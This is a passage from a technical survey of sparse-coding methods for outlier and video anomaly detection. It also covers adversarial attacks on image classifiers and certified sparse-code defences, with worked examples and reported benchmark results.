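where p is the probability that an input is unknown. The first term counts known inputs that the system rejects, and the second counts unknown inputs that it accepts. On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, the distributions of the two errors in training were close to those of known and unknown inputs at test time. This supports using wrong labels as a substitute for unknown classes, at least when the unknown classes are other digits.

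The calculation still needs a value for p, and a wrong guess gives a wrong threshold. If strangers are rare, a small p gives a loose threshold that accepts more of them. Mahdavi and Carvalho regard the choice of threshold as the critical part of all such methods, because it depends on where the system operates and how distinct the classes are. They warn that a threshold may reject an image that differs only slightly from what a network learned. Oza and Patel's network has no error vector, so a scarf absent from its training images would probably raise the reconstruction error under every label, including the correct one.

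## Finding outliers without class labels in image collections and video

The rejection methods in the previous section need training images sorted into classes. A folder of web photographs or a week of surveillance video has no such labels, so the dictionary for each item has to be the rest of the data. Items that fit this dictionary are called inliers.

### Coding each item from the others

Take N images with n pixels each, scale every image to length 1, and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix X. For each image xᵢ, find the code z that solves

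minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to Xz = xᵢ and zᵢ = 0

The condition zᵢ = 0 stops an image from representing itself. Elhamifar and Vidal introduced this way of representing each data point by the others in 2009 to sort unlabelled data into groups. If each person's photographs lie in their own low-dimensional subspace, the code of one photograph should use only photographs of the same person, so the codes can be used to group the photographs by person.

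Soltanolkotabi and Candès (2011), in *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers*, used the same codes to find images that belong to no group. Their test uses only the size of the code, ‖z‖₁. To see why size matters, suppose an image is an even mixture of d perpendicular images. Each coefficient is 1/√d, so the d coefficients add up to √d. The total is about 3 for an image from a nine-dimensional subspace and about 45 for an image that points in a random direction among the 2,016 dimensions of a 48 × 42 photograph. Both totals fall when there are more images to choose from, but the gap between √d and √n, where n is the number of pixels, remains.

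The rule flags image i as an outlier if ‖zᵢ‖₁ exceeds λ(γ)√n, where γ = (N − 1)/n is the number of other images per dimension and

- λ(γ) = √(2/π) / √γ for γ between 1 and e
- λ(γ) = √(2/(πe)) / √(ln γ) for γ above e

The threshold falls as γ grows because, in a larger collection, even an outlier has some images that point roughly its way.

The guarantee assumes that inliers lie exactly in their subspaces and that outliers are independent and spread uniformly over all directions. The test then finds every outlier with high probability, even if outliers far outnumber inliers and their number grows exponentially with √n. An earlier guarantee by Lerman and Zhang allowed at most about as many outliers as there are inliers in a single subspace. If the inliers are also spread evenly within their subspaces, and d/n is small enough, the test flags no inliers.

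Soltanolkotabi and Candès could prove this only for a threshold smaller by a factor of √e, or about 1.65, and conjectured that the larger threshold also works. They tested both on artificial data with five-dimensional subspaces, as many outliers as inliers, and γ of about 20.

| Dimensions n | Conjectured threshold | Proven threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.98 | 1.20 | The conjectured threshold finds all outliers but flags a few inliers |
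| 100 | 2.80 | 1.70 | The conjectured threshold makes no mistakes, and the proven one does poorly |
| 200 | 3.95 | 2.40 | Neither makes mistakes |

An inlier can also need a large code if it lies in an unusual part of its own subspace. Suppose a two-dimensional subspace contains the images (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), which point in almost the same direction, and a third image (0, 1). The third image equals 10 times the second minus 9.95 times the first, so the absolute values of its coefficients sum to 19.95. A photograph lit from the far left has the same problem in a collection where most photographs of that person are lit from the front.

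Real face collections differ from the model. Photographs contain noise, and *Robust subspace clustering* (Soltanolkotabi, Elhamifar and Candès, 2013) later extended the theory of grouping to allow for it. A stranger's photograph is also far from a random direction, since all face images point in similar directions. And a collection usually has fewer photographs than pixels, so γ is below 1, where the threshold is undefined and most images have no exact code. A solver that tolerates some misfit can leave part of a stranger's image unexplained instead of using large coefficients, which makes the size of the code alone a weaker sign of an outlier.

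### A random walk on the codes

*Provable Self-Representation Based Outlier Detection in a Union of Subspaces* (You, Robinson and Vidal, 2017) detects outliers by which images each code uses, rather than by the size of the code. If inliers lie in low-dimensional subspaces, an inlier's code needs only other inliers. An outlier has no such subspace, so its code typically mixes inliers and outliers. Following the codes from image to image can therefore lead from an outlier to an inlier, but not from an inlier to an outlier.

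You and colleagues treat the images as nodes of a graph. A random walker at image i moves to image j with probability |zⱼ| / ‖z‖₁, where z is the sparse code of image i. An inlier's code uses only other inliers, so a walker that reaches an inlier can never return to an outlier. The algorithm starts the walk at an image chosen uniformly at random and flags as outliers the images where the walker spends almost no time.

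A collection of five images shows the effect. Inliers A, B and C each put half of their weight on each of the other two. Outlier D puts half of its weight on A and half on outlier E, and E puts half on B and half on D. At the start, D and E together hold 40 per cent of the probability. Half of what they hold moves to the inliers at every step, so after ten steps they hold 0.04 per cent. Averaged over 1,000 steps, D and E have a probability of about 0.0002 each, while A, B and C have about 0.33 each. The algorithm uses this average rather than the probabilities at the last step because the average always converges, while the probabilities themselves can oscillate between images for ever.

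The codes come from a penalty that mixes the two norms:

minimise 0.95‖r‖₁ + 0.025‖r‖₂² + (μ/2)‖xⱼ − Xr‖₂² subject to rⱼ = 0

The small ℓ2 term spreads the weight over more images. Without it, the codes could be so sparse that some inliers appear in no other image's code, and the walk would never return to them.

You and colleagues prove that the walk separates outliers from inliers perfectly, if it runs for ever, under three conditions:

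- Each inlier's code uses only images from its own subspace. This holds if, after the best reconstruction from that subspace alone, some image in the subspace matches the remaining error better than any image outside it, by a margin of about 0.05.
- Within each subspace, the walk can get from any image to any other.
- Every group of outliers has at least one link that leads out of the group.

The last condition fails when outliers resemble one another. If D and E in the example are represented only by each other, they keep their 40 per cent indefinitely, 0.2 each, the same as A, B and C. Two copies of one odd picture would do this. They would also pass the ℓ1-norm test, because each copy needs only a coefficient of 1 on the other, which gives the smallest possible ℓ1 norm for unit-length images. Twenty photographs of one stranger under different lamps cause the same problem, because they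 form a subspace and cannot be distinguished from a small class of inliers without labels.

### Faces and objects

Chong You and colleagues tested the method on the Extended Yale B faces at 48 × 42 pixels. The inliers were all 64 photographs of one person, and the outliers were photographs of other people. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random outlier is scored as more unusual than a random inlier, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They compared the method with others including the ℓ1-norm test and Outlier Pursuit, which fits a single low-dimensional subspace to the whole collection and treats the images that do not fit as outliers. They also tested it on two collections of object photographs, coding neural network features for Caltech-256 and pixels for Coil-100.

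| Inliers | Outliers | ℓ1-norm test | Outlier Pursuit | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, 1 person | 35% | 0.844 | 0.972 | 0.986 |
| Yale, 3 people | 15% | 0.848 | 0.968 | 0.985 |
| Caltech-256, 1 category | 50% | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.948 |
| Caltech-256, 5 categories | 50% | 0.774 | 0.629 | 0.913 |
| Coil-100, 1 object | 50% | 0.991 | 0.908 | 0.997 |
| Coil-100, 7 objects | 15% | 0.991 | 0.822 | 0.996 |

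(The text of the paper gives 25 per cent outliers for the first row, where its table gives 35.)

The random walk did best in every test, but its advantage over the ℓ1-norm test varied with the data. On Coil-100 both were almost perfect, so the ℓ1 norm of the code is enough to detect most outliers. On faces and on Caltech-256, the walk was far better, although it starts from similar codes. The walk also adds little computation. For the 226 images of the three-person test, the whole method took 0.27 seconds and the ℓ1-norm test took 0.31.

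Outlier Pursuit does well on faces because even three people's photographs fit into one fairly small subspace. It does worse as the number of object categories grows. Two methods that compare images directly, without codes, did little better than guessing on faces, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.56. Chong You and colleagues point out that photographs of two people under the same lighting can be more alike, pixel by pixel, than photographs of one person under different lighting.

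The face test used at most one photograph of each stranger, so it did not include the case in which the method fails. The results therefore apply to collections in which no outlier resembles another. The parameter μ was tuned for each collection, although on the Yale faces the method worked well over a wide range of values.

In a separate test with 64 photographs of one person and ten strangers, You and colleagues looked at the images that each method ranked as most unusual. Most of the inliers wrongly included were photographs with large shadows from extreme lighting.

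### Dictionaries learned from contaminated data

Self-representation codes each item over all the others, which takes a lot of computation for a large collection. Learning a small dictionary from the collection and flagging the items that it reconstructs badly takes less computation. But the outliers are part of the training data, and dictionary learning normally minimises squared errors, so a few extreme items can shift atoms towards themselves.

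de Araujo, Hirata and Rakotomamonjy (2017), in *Concave Losses for Robust Dictionary Learning*, give each item a weight that falls as its reconstruction error u grows. Using the plain error u as the loss, instead of its square, gives a weight proportional to 1/u, so an item with ten times the error counts for a tenth as much. Using the logarithm of the error gives a weight of roughly 1/u², or a hundredth. Regularized robust coding treats the pixels of a damaged face in a similar way, but here the weights apply to whole items.

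In a test with 500 points in two clusters and 50 outliers far away from them, de Araujo and colleagues counted how many of the 50 largest reconstruction errors belonged to outliers. The count was 47 with the logarithmic loss, 27 with the plain error, and zero with K-SVD, a standard dictionary-learning algorithm that uses squared errors.

A dictionary with more atoms than the data have dimensions can reconstruct almost anything, including outliers, if the sparsity penalty is weak. De Araujo and colleagues therefore set the initial weights using batches of fewer atoms than the data have dimensions, because such batches can fit most items but not the outliers. On artificial data with 32 dimensions, this initialization improved detection when the dictionary had well over 32 atoms.

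### The sparse reconstruction cost

Researchers on surveillance video usually avoid contamination by training only on normal footage. Normal events are easy to collect, and nobody can list all the abnormal ones in advance. Cong, Yuan and Liu proposed a sparse method of this kind in 2011 and published the journal version, *Abnormal Event Detection in Crowded Scenes using Sparse Representation*, in 2013.

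The method describes motion rather than appearance. It estimates how each pixel moves between frames and divides the video into image patches or short blocks. In each one, it counts the pixels moving in each of eight directions, with slow and fast motion counted separately, which gives 16 numbers. Joining the numbers from neighbouring patches or blocks produces a vector y that describes an event. The vector can cover the whole frame, which suits events such as a crowd scattering, or one place over several frames, which suits events such as a cyclist among pedestrians.

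Fitting a probability model to high-dimensional vectors takes a lot of data. For whole-frame events, Cong and colleagues had 400 training vectors of 320 numbers each, while the covariance matrix of a Gaussian in 320 dimensions has 51,360 distinct entries. Sparse coding needs only enough training examples to reconstruct the input by combining them.

From the normal vectors, the method selects a small dictionary Φ, using a penalty that keeps or drops each candidate as a whole. It also learns a weight for each atom, which is lower if the atom represents a frequent event. With the weights on the diagonal of a matrix W, the sparse reconstruction cost of a new event y is

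S(y) = ½‖y − Φx‖₂² + λ‖Wx‖₁

where x is the code that makes this sum as small as possible. The system reports an abnormal event if the cost exceeds a threshold.

Suppose λ = 0.1 and all vectors have length 1. If y equals an atom with weight 1, and no other atom resembles it, the best coefficient is 0.9 and the cost is 0.095. If the atom has weight 3 because its event was rare in training, the best coefficient is 0.7 and the cost rises to 0.255. If y is perpendicular to every atom, the code is zero and the cost is 0.5. Because of the weights, an event seen once in training gets an intermediate score.

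The formula assigns a high cost both to inputs whose codes have a large ℓ1 norm and to inputs the dictionary cannot fully reproduce. When the dictionary can reproduce every input exactly and λ is very small, almost all of the cost comes from the second term, so the cost ranks inputs by the ℓ1 norm of their codes, much as Soltanolkotabi and Candès do. When part of an input cannot be reproduced, the first term measures that part, which the ℓ1 norm alone misses. Cong and colleagues report that the cost detects abnormal events better than the sparsity concentration index.

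### Fixed combinations of atoms

Solving for a code in every block of every frame is slow. Cong and colleagues' method took 3.8 seconds per frame on Ped1, a set of clips of pedestrians on a university campus. *Abnormal Event Detection at 150 FPS in MATLAB* (Lu, Shi and Jia, 2013) removed the search for the right atoms by deciding during training which atoms may appear together.

The method learns a list of combinations, each with ten atoms, for every location in the picture. Each round of training fits one combination to as many of the remaining training vectors as possible, subject to a limit on the reconstruction error, and then removes the vectors that it represents well enough. Training stops when no vectors are left, so the number of combinations depends on how varied the normal events are at that location. In 150 surveillance videos with 208 locations each, the average was about ten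 combinations per location. Many locations where nothing moved needed only one.

Testing a vector x then takes one least-squares fit per combination, with the error

‖(Sᵢ(SᵢᵀSᵢ)⁻¹Sᵢᵀ − I)x‖₂²

The system computes the matrix in brackets in advance. It accepts x as normal as soon as one combination gives an error below the threshold, which happens on average after checking a third of the list. For 208 locations, this takes about 660 multiplications of a 100 × 100 matrix by a vector per frame. On Ped1, processing took 7 milliseconds per frame, most of it spent computing the features. This was about 545 times faster than the method of Cong and colleagues, though on a somewhat faster computer. The updated project page, *Abnormal Event Detection at 150 FPS 1000 FPS in MATLAB (Single Core)*, gives a speed of 1,000 to 1,200 frames per second.

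The restriction also makes the detector stricter. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten atoms from a dictionary of 100, and some of them may reproduce an abnormal event unlike any normal event. A list of ten combinations is much less likely to include one of these. Lu and colleagues note that a very long list would bring the error close to zero even for abnormal events, so the method has to keep the list short.

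The table compares results on the 36 test clips of Ped1. The frame-level scores count a frame as detected if the system flags anything in it, even in the wrong place. The pixel-level score requires the system to find more than 40 per cent of the abnormal pixels, so random guessing scores well below 50 per cent. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the share of abnormal frames missed equals the share of normal frames flagged. Two of the methods do not use sparse codes: mixtures of dynamic textures (a probability model of moving patterns) and Antic and Ommer's video parsing.

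| Method | Frame AUROC | Equal error rate | Pixel AUROC | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic textures | 81.8% | 25% | 44.1% | 25 |
| Cong and colleagues | 86% | 19% | 46.1% | 3.8 |
| Video parsing | 91% | 18% | 76% | 5 to 10 |
| Lu and colleagues | 91.8% | 15% | 63.8% | 0.007 |

All the figures come from the paper by Lu and colleagues. Its table gives a pixel AUROC of 13.3 per cent for the method of Cong and colleagues and 46.1 per cent for an older method, but the detection rates beside them suggest that the two entries were swapped.

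Lu and colleagues also replaced their training procedure with ordinary subspace clustering, which sets the number of groups in advance. The frame AUROC dropped to 68.4 per cent, so fixed combinations help only if they cover the normal events closely. In a two-hour recording of a subway station, their method found all 19 unusual events at the exit gate with two false alarms, and 57 of 66 at the entrance with four false alarms. An earlier sparse method that searched for atoms anew each time found 60 of the 66 entrance events with five false alarms. Compared with searching, their method is mainly faster, with about equal accuracy on the subway recording and better accuracy on Ped1.

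### What each method thresholds

| Method | Dictionary | Quantity that marks an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Soltanolkotabi and Candés | All other items | Large ℓ1 norm of an exact code |
| You and colleagues | All other items | Low average probability in a random walk |
| de Araujo and colleagues | Learned from contaminated data | Large reconstruction error |
| Cong and colleagues | Selected normal events | Large reconstruction error plus weighted ℓ1 norm |
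| Lu and colleagues | Learned combinations of atoms | Large error under the best combination |

The methods in the last three rows can use reconstruction error to detect outliers because their dictionaries lack the pixel atoms of robust SRC. However, an inlier with local damage also has a large error, so a shadow or a smear on the lens can raise a false alarm. This may be acceptable in surveillance, where a person can check the flagged clip.

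The ℓ1 norm and the reconstruction error depend only on one item and its code. The random walk depends on the codes of the whole collection, so it can flag an item with a small code and a good fit if no inlier's code uses that item. A video system cannot easily use this information, because it has to evaluate each event as it arrives and its dictionary contains only normal events to begin with. The walk also ranks items relative to each other, so adding images to the collection can change the score of an existing image.

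### Video detection in 2026

Researchers now use neural networks for this task but still test them on the same footage. *Forward Consistency Learning with Gated Context Aggregation for Video Anomaly Detection* (2026), for example, reports tests on Ped1, its companion set Ped2, Avenue and ShanghaiTech. Lu and colleagues created Avenue for their 2013 paper, and the version that the Chinese University of Hong Kong distributes has 16 training and 21 test videos with 30,652 frames. ShanghaiTech is larger and more varied, with 330 training and 107 test videos.

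Many networks also learn from normal video alone. Some reconstruct each frame and treat a large error as evidence of an anomaly, but a powerful network can reconstruct abnormal frames well too. One remedy is to store a set of normal patterns in a memory, which serves as a dictionary, and require the network to reconstruct its input from a few of them. Safaei and Kazemi (2026), in *MS2CAST*, point out that such memories can also raise the error on normal frames and make the system specific to one scene.

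The other remedy is prediction, as in Safaei and Kazemi's network, which predicts the next frame from the previous four. An event that unfolds differently from those in the training video therefore causes a large prediction error. They report results on Ped2, Avenue and ShanghaiTech that are competitive with the best methods, using less than 1 GB of graphics memory.

Other systems use general-purpose models that link images and text. *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026) compares each picture with short descriptions of events. It reached a frame AUROC of 89.26 per cent on Avenue but only 70.26 per cent on ShanghaiTech, where its four fixed descriptions did not cover events such as cycling and skateboarding. A dictionary of normal events does not need a list of event descriptions. *No Need For Real Anomaly* (2026) uses a multimodal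 language model without training on real anomalies, and reached a pixel AUROC of 87.68 per cent on Ped2. This is not directly comparable with Lu and colleagues' 63.8 per cent, which is for Ped1.

*Look Inside Each Video* (Song and Lee, 2026) showed that the usual score, AUROC pooled over all test videos, mostly compares frames from different videos. This weakness also affects the older results. Suppose a test set has 100 videos, each with 10 abnormal and 90 normal frames. Pooling gives 9 million pairs of an abnormal and a normal frame, but only 90,000 of them, or 1 per cent, come from the same video. If a detector went from guessing to perfectly ranking the frames within each video, and its comparisons between videos stayed the same, its pooled score would rise by at most half a percentage point.

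On a version of ShanghaiTech whose training videos are labelled normal or abnormal, Song and Lee gave all frames in each video the same score. Such scores cannot show when an event happens, but the pooled AUROC was 97.18 per cent. On the different split used for methods trained only on normal video, a single score per video can reach at most 75.78 per cent. Song and Lee's own detector, TrajVAD-P, reached 88.59 per cent on that split, but fell to 61.92 per cent when they replaced its frame scores with each video's average. On Ped2 and Avenue, several per cent of the pairs of normal and abnormal frames that AUROC compares come from the same video, which is more than on the larger sets but still a small minority.

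Evaluations also often rescale the scores in a way that a live system cannot. *Strictly Causal Streaming Video Anomaly Detection with a Theoretically-Grounded State-Space Core* (2026) follows the standard protocol for Ped2 and Avenue, which rescales the scores of each clip so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This requires the whole clip, and it gives every clip a frame with the top score, even if nothing unusual happens in it. A live system has to apply one threshold to the raw scores as they arrive, and a high AUROC after rescaling is poor evidence that any single threshold would work.

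## Perturbations chosen by an adversary

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, often invisible to people, that an attacker computes from the classifier itself to produce a wrong answer. The damage in the face experiments did not depend on the classifier, since a scarf covers the same pixels whichever method later identifies the face. The choice of damage also matters for SRC. In the six-pixel example, raising pixel 5 by 6,000 left the answer unchanged, but raising pixels 5 and 6 by 1 each produced a tie.

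### Small, dense and aimed at the answer

An attacker usually works within a limit on the size of the perturbation e. An ℓ∞ limit of ε means that no pixel may change by more than ε, while an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit means that the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of e may not exceed ε. Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, which gives the effect of each pixel on the loss. Under an ℓ∞ limit, a single-step attack changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

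Suppose a classifier scores a 96 × 84 image by a weighted sum of its pixels, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, moving each of the 8,064 pixels by 0.02 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 8,064 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 1.6. Changes of the same size with random signs nearly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.018, some 90 times less.

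SRC relies on most entries of e being zero, but an attack that changes every pixel leaves none at zero. Wright and Ma's cross-and-bouquet theorem allows errors in almost every pixel, but only if their positions and signs are random, and an attacker chooses both. The ℓ1 norm is also a poor measure of such an error. Changing all 8,064 pixels by 0.02 gives an ℓ1 norm of 161, the same as turning 161 pixels from black to white, but an ℓ2 norm of only 1.8, compared with 12.7 for the 161 pixels. A version of SRC that allows a small misfit can handle dense errors, but it guarantees only that the code is close to the true one.

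### A dictionary of attacks

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, extended the face model to attacks on neural networks. They replaced the free error vector with a combination of known perturbations:

y = Ax + Bc

A holds the training images, grouped by class, as in SRC. Each column of B is the perturbation that an attack produces on one training image. B has a block for each pair of class and attack type (ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞), so 38 people and three attack types give 114 blocks. B resembles the dictionaries of scarves and sunglasses, except that its columns depend on the network under attack.

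Many networks compute in a way that should make a new attack a combination of old ones. A network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, divides the space of images into regions and acts as a linear function within each. With r classes, the gradients in one region lie in a subspace of at most r dimensions. If the region containing a new image also contains training images of the same class, their gradients can help build the gradient at the new image.

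This argument fits the ℓ2 attack, which is a rescaled gradient. It fits the ℓ∞ attack less well, because that attack keeps only the signs of the gradient, and the signs of a sum of gradients need not be a linear combination of the signs of each gradient. For example, the gradients (3, −1) and (−1, 3) add up to (2, 2), whose signs are (1, 1), but no linear combination of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) gives (1, 1). Attacks with many steps may also cross several regions. For such attacks, the model is an approximation that only experiments can justify.

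Thaker and colleagues look for a solution that uses few blocks, however many atoms it uses within each. Writing xᵢ for the part of x in class i and cᵢⱼ for the part of c in class i and attack type j, they solve

minimise Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖₂ + Σᵢⱼ ‖cᵢⱼ‖₂ subject to y = Ax + Bc

This is an ℓ1 penalty between blocks and an ℓ2 penalty within them. Coefficients of 3 and 4 add 5 to the penalty if they are in the same block and 7 if they are in different ones. In practice, Thaker and colleagues allow a small error in the fit. Their solver is a form of Homotopy that adds whole blocks. Each round, it adds the class block and the attack type that best match the unexplained part of the input, then solves again over only the chosen blocks.

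The predicted class is the i with the smallest ‖y − Bc − Aᵢxᵢ‖₂, which is SRC's class residual with Bc in place of e. The predicted attack type is the j whose block for that class best fits y − Ax. The method therefore assigns an attack type even to a clean image and does not determine whether an attack took place.

### When the right blocks win

The method recovers the correct pair of blocks for every input that this pair can build if, and only if, building the input from that pair always costs less than building it from the others. Thaker and colleagues turn this into a condition on angles. For an image v and a block D of m atoms of length 1, they define the angle θ by

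cos θ = ‖Dᵀv‖₂ / (√m ‖v‖₂)

If a block has a single atom, the angle between v and the block is the ordinary angle between v and the line through that atom. Let γ be the largest angle between any image built from the correct pair of blocks and the nearer of those two blocks. Let θ be the smallest angle between any such image and any wrong block. Recovery is certain if γ < θ.

The proof shows that, up to a common factor, the correct pair can represent y with an objective value of at most ‖y‖₂/cos γ, while the wrong blocks give at least ‖y‖₂/cos θ. For example, if γ is 45° and θ is 60°, an input of length 1 has a value of at most 1.41 with the correct pair and at least 2 with the wrong blocks.

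Faces, the data the model was built for, do not meet this condition. Suppose one person's photographs and attacks together span nine dimensions. Over nine perpendicular directions, the squared cosines for each block average 1/9, so in some direction neither block's squared cosine exceeds 2/9, which makes γ at least 62°. In the Yale database, photographs of different people at 96 × 84 pixels have an average inner product of about 0.51, so θ is at most 59° for some people. More dimensions make γ larger still. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work on faces, but the theorem would not explain why.

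### Results on faces and digits

Thaker and colleagues trained a small network on the Yale faces. It recognised 96.3 per cent of clean photographs before they attacked it. The table compares the network, a block-sparse code that uses only the training photographs, and the full method. Random guessing would identify the attack type correctly a third of the time.

| Attack on Yale faces | Network | Photographs only | Photographs and attacks | Attack type correct |
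|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.02 | 15.1% | 79% | 97% | 52% |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.75 | 4.2% | 51% | 96% | 76% |
| ℓ1, ε = 15 | 53.7% | 81% | 96% | 39% |

The appendix gives the ℓ∞ limit as 0.1. The attack atoms clearly help identify the person, but they are much less reliable for identifying the attack, and hardly better than guessing for ℓ1 attacks.

The attack dictionary can also clean images for the network. When Thaker and colleagues passed the part Aᵢxᵢ of the winning class to the original network, it recognised 87 to 93 per cent of the attacked faces. Without attack atoms, the same procedure led to 2 or 3 per cent being recognised, which is about chance level for 38 people.

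On the MNIST digits, the full method recognised 94 per cent of clean images, compared with 99 per cent for the network. Thaker and colleagues also tried three attacks not in the dictionary.

| Attack on digits | In dictionary | Network | Images only | Images and attacks | Attack type correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | Yes | 0.03% | 54% | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| ℓ2, ε = 2 | Yes | 44.1% | 76% | 85.3% | 46% |
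| ℓ1, ε = 10 | Yes | 42.0% | 75% | 86.0% | 36.6% |
| ℓ∞ with momentum | No | 0.02% | 59.5% | 74.3% | 79.0% |
| ℓ2, Carlini–Wagner | No | 0% | 89.1% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| ℓ2, DDN | No | 0% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 57.8% |

The attack atoms still help against the ℓ∞ attack with momentum, which is similar to the attack in the dictionary. Against the two unfamiliar ℓ2 attacks, the atoms lower accuracy by about two points. Both ℓ2 attacks search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network, which is probably why they have little effect on a different classifier. All three attacks use norms that the dictionary covers, so the test does not show what happens with a different kind of change, such as a small rotation or a printed sticker. Such a change would cause the same problem as an unfamiliar covering does for an occlusion dictionary.

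The attacks in both tables were computed against the neural network, not the block-sparse classifier, so the results show that perturbations computed for one model often fail against a very different one. Thaker and colleagues compared their digit results with those of networks trained on attacked images. The best method for training against all three norms together averaged 67.8 per cent over the first three attacks, compared with 82.8 per cent for the block-sparse code. That comparison favours the code if, as is usual, the trained networks were tested on attacks computed against them. Even so, a network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks did better than the code on those attacks, at 90.3 per cent.

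### The encoder gap

A guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows has to cover every perturbation up to a given size. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, proved one for a classifier that computes a sparse code over a learned dictionary and then applies a linear classifier to the code. The code minimises

½‖y − Ax‖₂² + λ‖x‖₁

Let r = y − Ax be the part of the input that the code does not reconstruct. At the solution, every used atom aᵢ has |⟨aᵢ, r⟩| = λ, and every unused atom has |⟨aᵢ, r⟩| ≤ λ. The slack λ − |⟨aᵢ, r⟩| measures how far an unused atom is from entering the code. The encoder gap τₛ is the (s + 1)th smallest slack, so all but s atoms have slack at least τₛ.

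With λ = 0.2 and five atoms, suppose the values of |⟨aᵢ, r⟩| are 0.20, 0.20, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.03. The slacks are 0, 0, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.17, so τ₂ = 0.05 and τ₃ = 0.12. If the attacker adds a perturbation of length ν, each inner product changes by at most ν directly and by at most another ν because the reconstruction Ax moves. Sulam and colleagues prove that the reconstruction moves no further than the input. An atom with a slack above 2ν therefore stays out of the code. Here, no perturbation shorter than 0.025 can bring in any of the last three atoms, and none shorter than 0.06 can bring in either of the last two.

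This limits the damage because a small change in an image can cause a large change in its code only if the code can use nearly parallel atoms with opposite signs. If τₛ > 2ν, the codes before and after the attack use the same s atoms at most. When any s atoms are nearly perpendicular, with restricted isometry constant δ, the difference h between the two codes satisfies

√(1 − δ) ‖h‖₂ ≤ ‖Ah‖₂ ≤ ν

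so the code moves by at most ν/√(1 − δ). Let ρ be the difference between the two highest class scores, and C the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The predicted class cannot change as long as

ν ≤ min{τₛ/2, ρ√(1 − δ)/C}

The system may pick whichever s gives the largest bound. A larger s gives a larger gap, but also a larger δ, because atoms are more likely to overlap when there are more of them. The choice of s therefore trades off the number of entries that must stay zero against the sensitivity of the rest. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) extends this trade-off to a wider class of predictors.

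The certificate also works for an image that an attacker has already changed. If the bound at the received image is at least ν, every image within ν of it, including the unknown original, gets the same label.

Computing δ exactly is generally infeasible, so Sulam and colleagues use bounds based on the inner products between atoms, such as (s − 1)M, where M is the largest of these products. Their artificial dictionary of 120 atoms in 100 dimensions had M = 0.054, so the bound is below 1, and therefore useful, up to s = 19. In the Yale photographs M is at least 0.52, and the bound exceeds 1 at s = 3. The certificate is therefore almost useless for SRC's dictionary of faces, and training has to keep the inner products between atoms small for the certificate to be useful.

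Sulam and colleagues attacked their sparse classifier directly on artificial data, and no attack within the certified size changed a label. On MNIST, they trained a dictionary of 256 atoms with a penalty that discourages overlap, and computed certificates for 200 test images. The share of images that were both correctly classified and certified was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, a standard method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer. Smoothing works with any classifier, but it needs many evaluations, and its guarantee can fail, with a probability of 0.01 per cent in this test. The sparse certificate is deterministic and takes little computation.

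The certified sizes are small. No slack exceeds λ, so the bound cannot exceed λ/2, which is 0.1 and 0.15 for the two trained models. A digit image with pixels between 0 and 1 has a length of about 9, so the ℓ2 attacks of length 2 in the table above correspond to about 0.2 for images scaled to length 1, which is above both limits. Raising λ raises the limit but also makes the codes cruder and the classifier less accurate.

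### Certified regions that are not balls

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, returned to a dictionary of training images, as in SRC, and classified each input by a vote among the images used in its sparse code. Their analysis relies on the fact that r, the part of the input the code leaves unexplained, is the point nearest to the input in the set of vectors whose inner product with every atom lies between −λ and λ. This set is a polyhedron, and the face on which r lies determines which atoms the code may use. All inputs whose nearest point falls on the same face therefore get the same class.

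The same fact improves the previous bound. Projecting two points onto a convex set never increases the distance between them, so a perturbation of length ν moves r by at most ν. An unused atom therefore stays unused whenever its slack exceeds ν, rather than 2ν, and the certified size can double wherever the gap is the limiting term.

In Pal and colleagues' result, each region consists of a face plus any positive amounts of the atoms active on it. An attacker can add any positive amount of those atoms to the input without changing the class. A limit on the length of the perturbation cannot describe such a region, because the limit is the same in every direction.

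Pal and colleagues tested randomized smoothing on MNIST images of length 1, and the accuracy it could certify fell below guessing at a perturbation of about 0.06. They also attacked the smoothed classifier with perturbations confined to the sparse classifier's certified regions, and its actual accuracy fell below guessing at about 0.4. By construction, these attacks cannot change the sparse classifier's answer. The regions therefore contain large perturbations that defeat smoothing, but this does not show that the sparse classifier is more robust overall. Perturbations that smoothing withstands and the sparse classifier does not are also easy to find, so Pal and colleagues combined the two methods. Their theory assumes clean training images that lie exactly in low-dimensional subspaces.

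### Attackers who know the defence

Without such a certificate, a defence has to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of it. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018) does this for a linear classifier that separates two digits, using a front end that keeps only the largest 2 per cent of an image's coefficients. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25 reduced the plain classifier's accuracy from 98.2 per cent to zero. With the front end, accuracy was 97.3 per cent against an attacker who knew only the classifier and 94.6 per cent against one who also knew the front end. The loss is small, but a linear classifier with two classes is the easiest case to defend.

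*Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to deep networks and colour photographs. Its front end codes small patches, keeps the largest few coefficients of each and rounds them to 1 or −1. Rounding stops an attacker from adjusting the coefficients that are kept. But a coefficient near the cut-off can still switch between zero and its full value, so robustness again depends on a gap between the kept and dropped coefficients. Rounding also has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so an attack that only follows the gradient can fail even when a successful perturbation exists.

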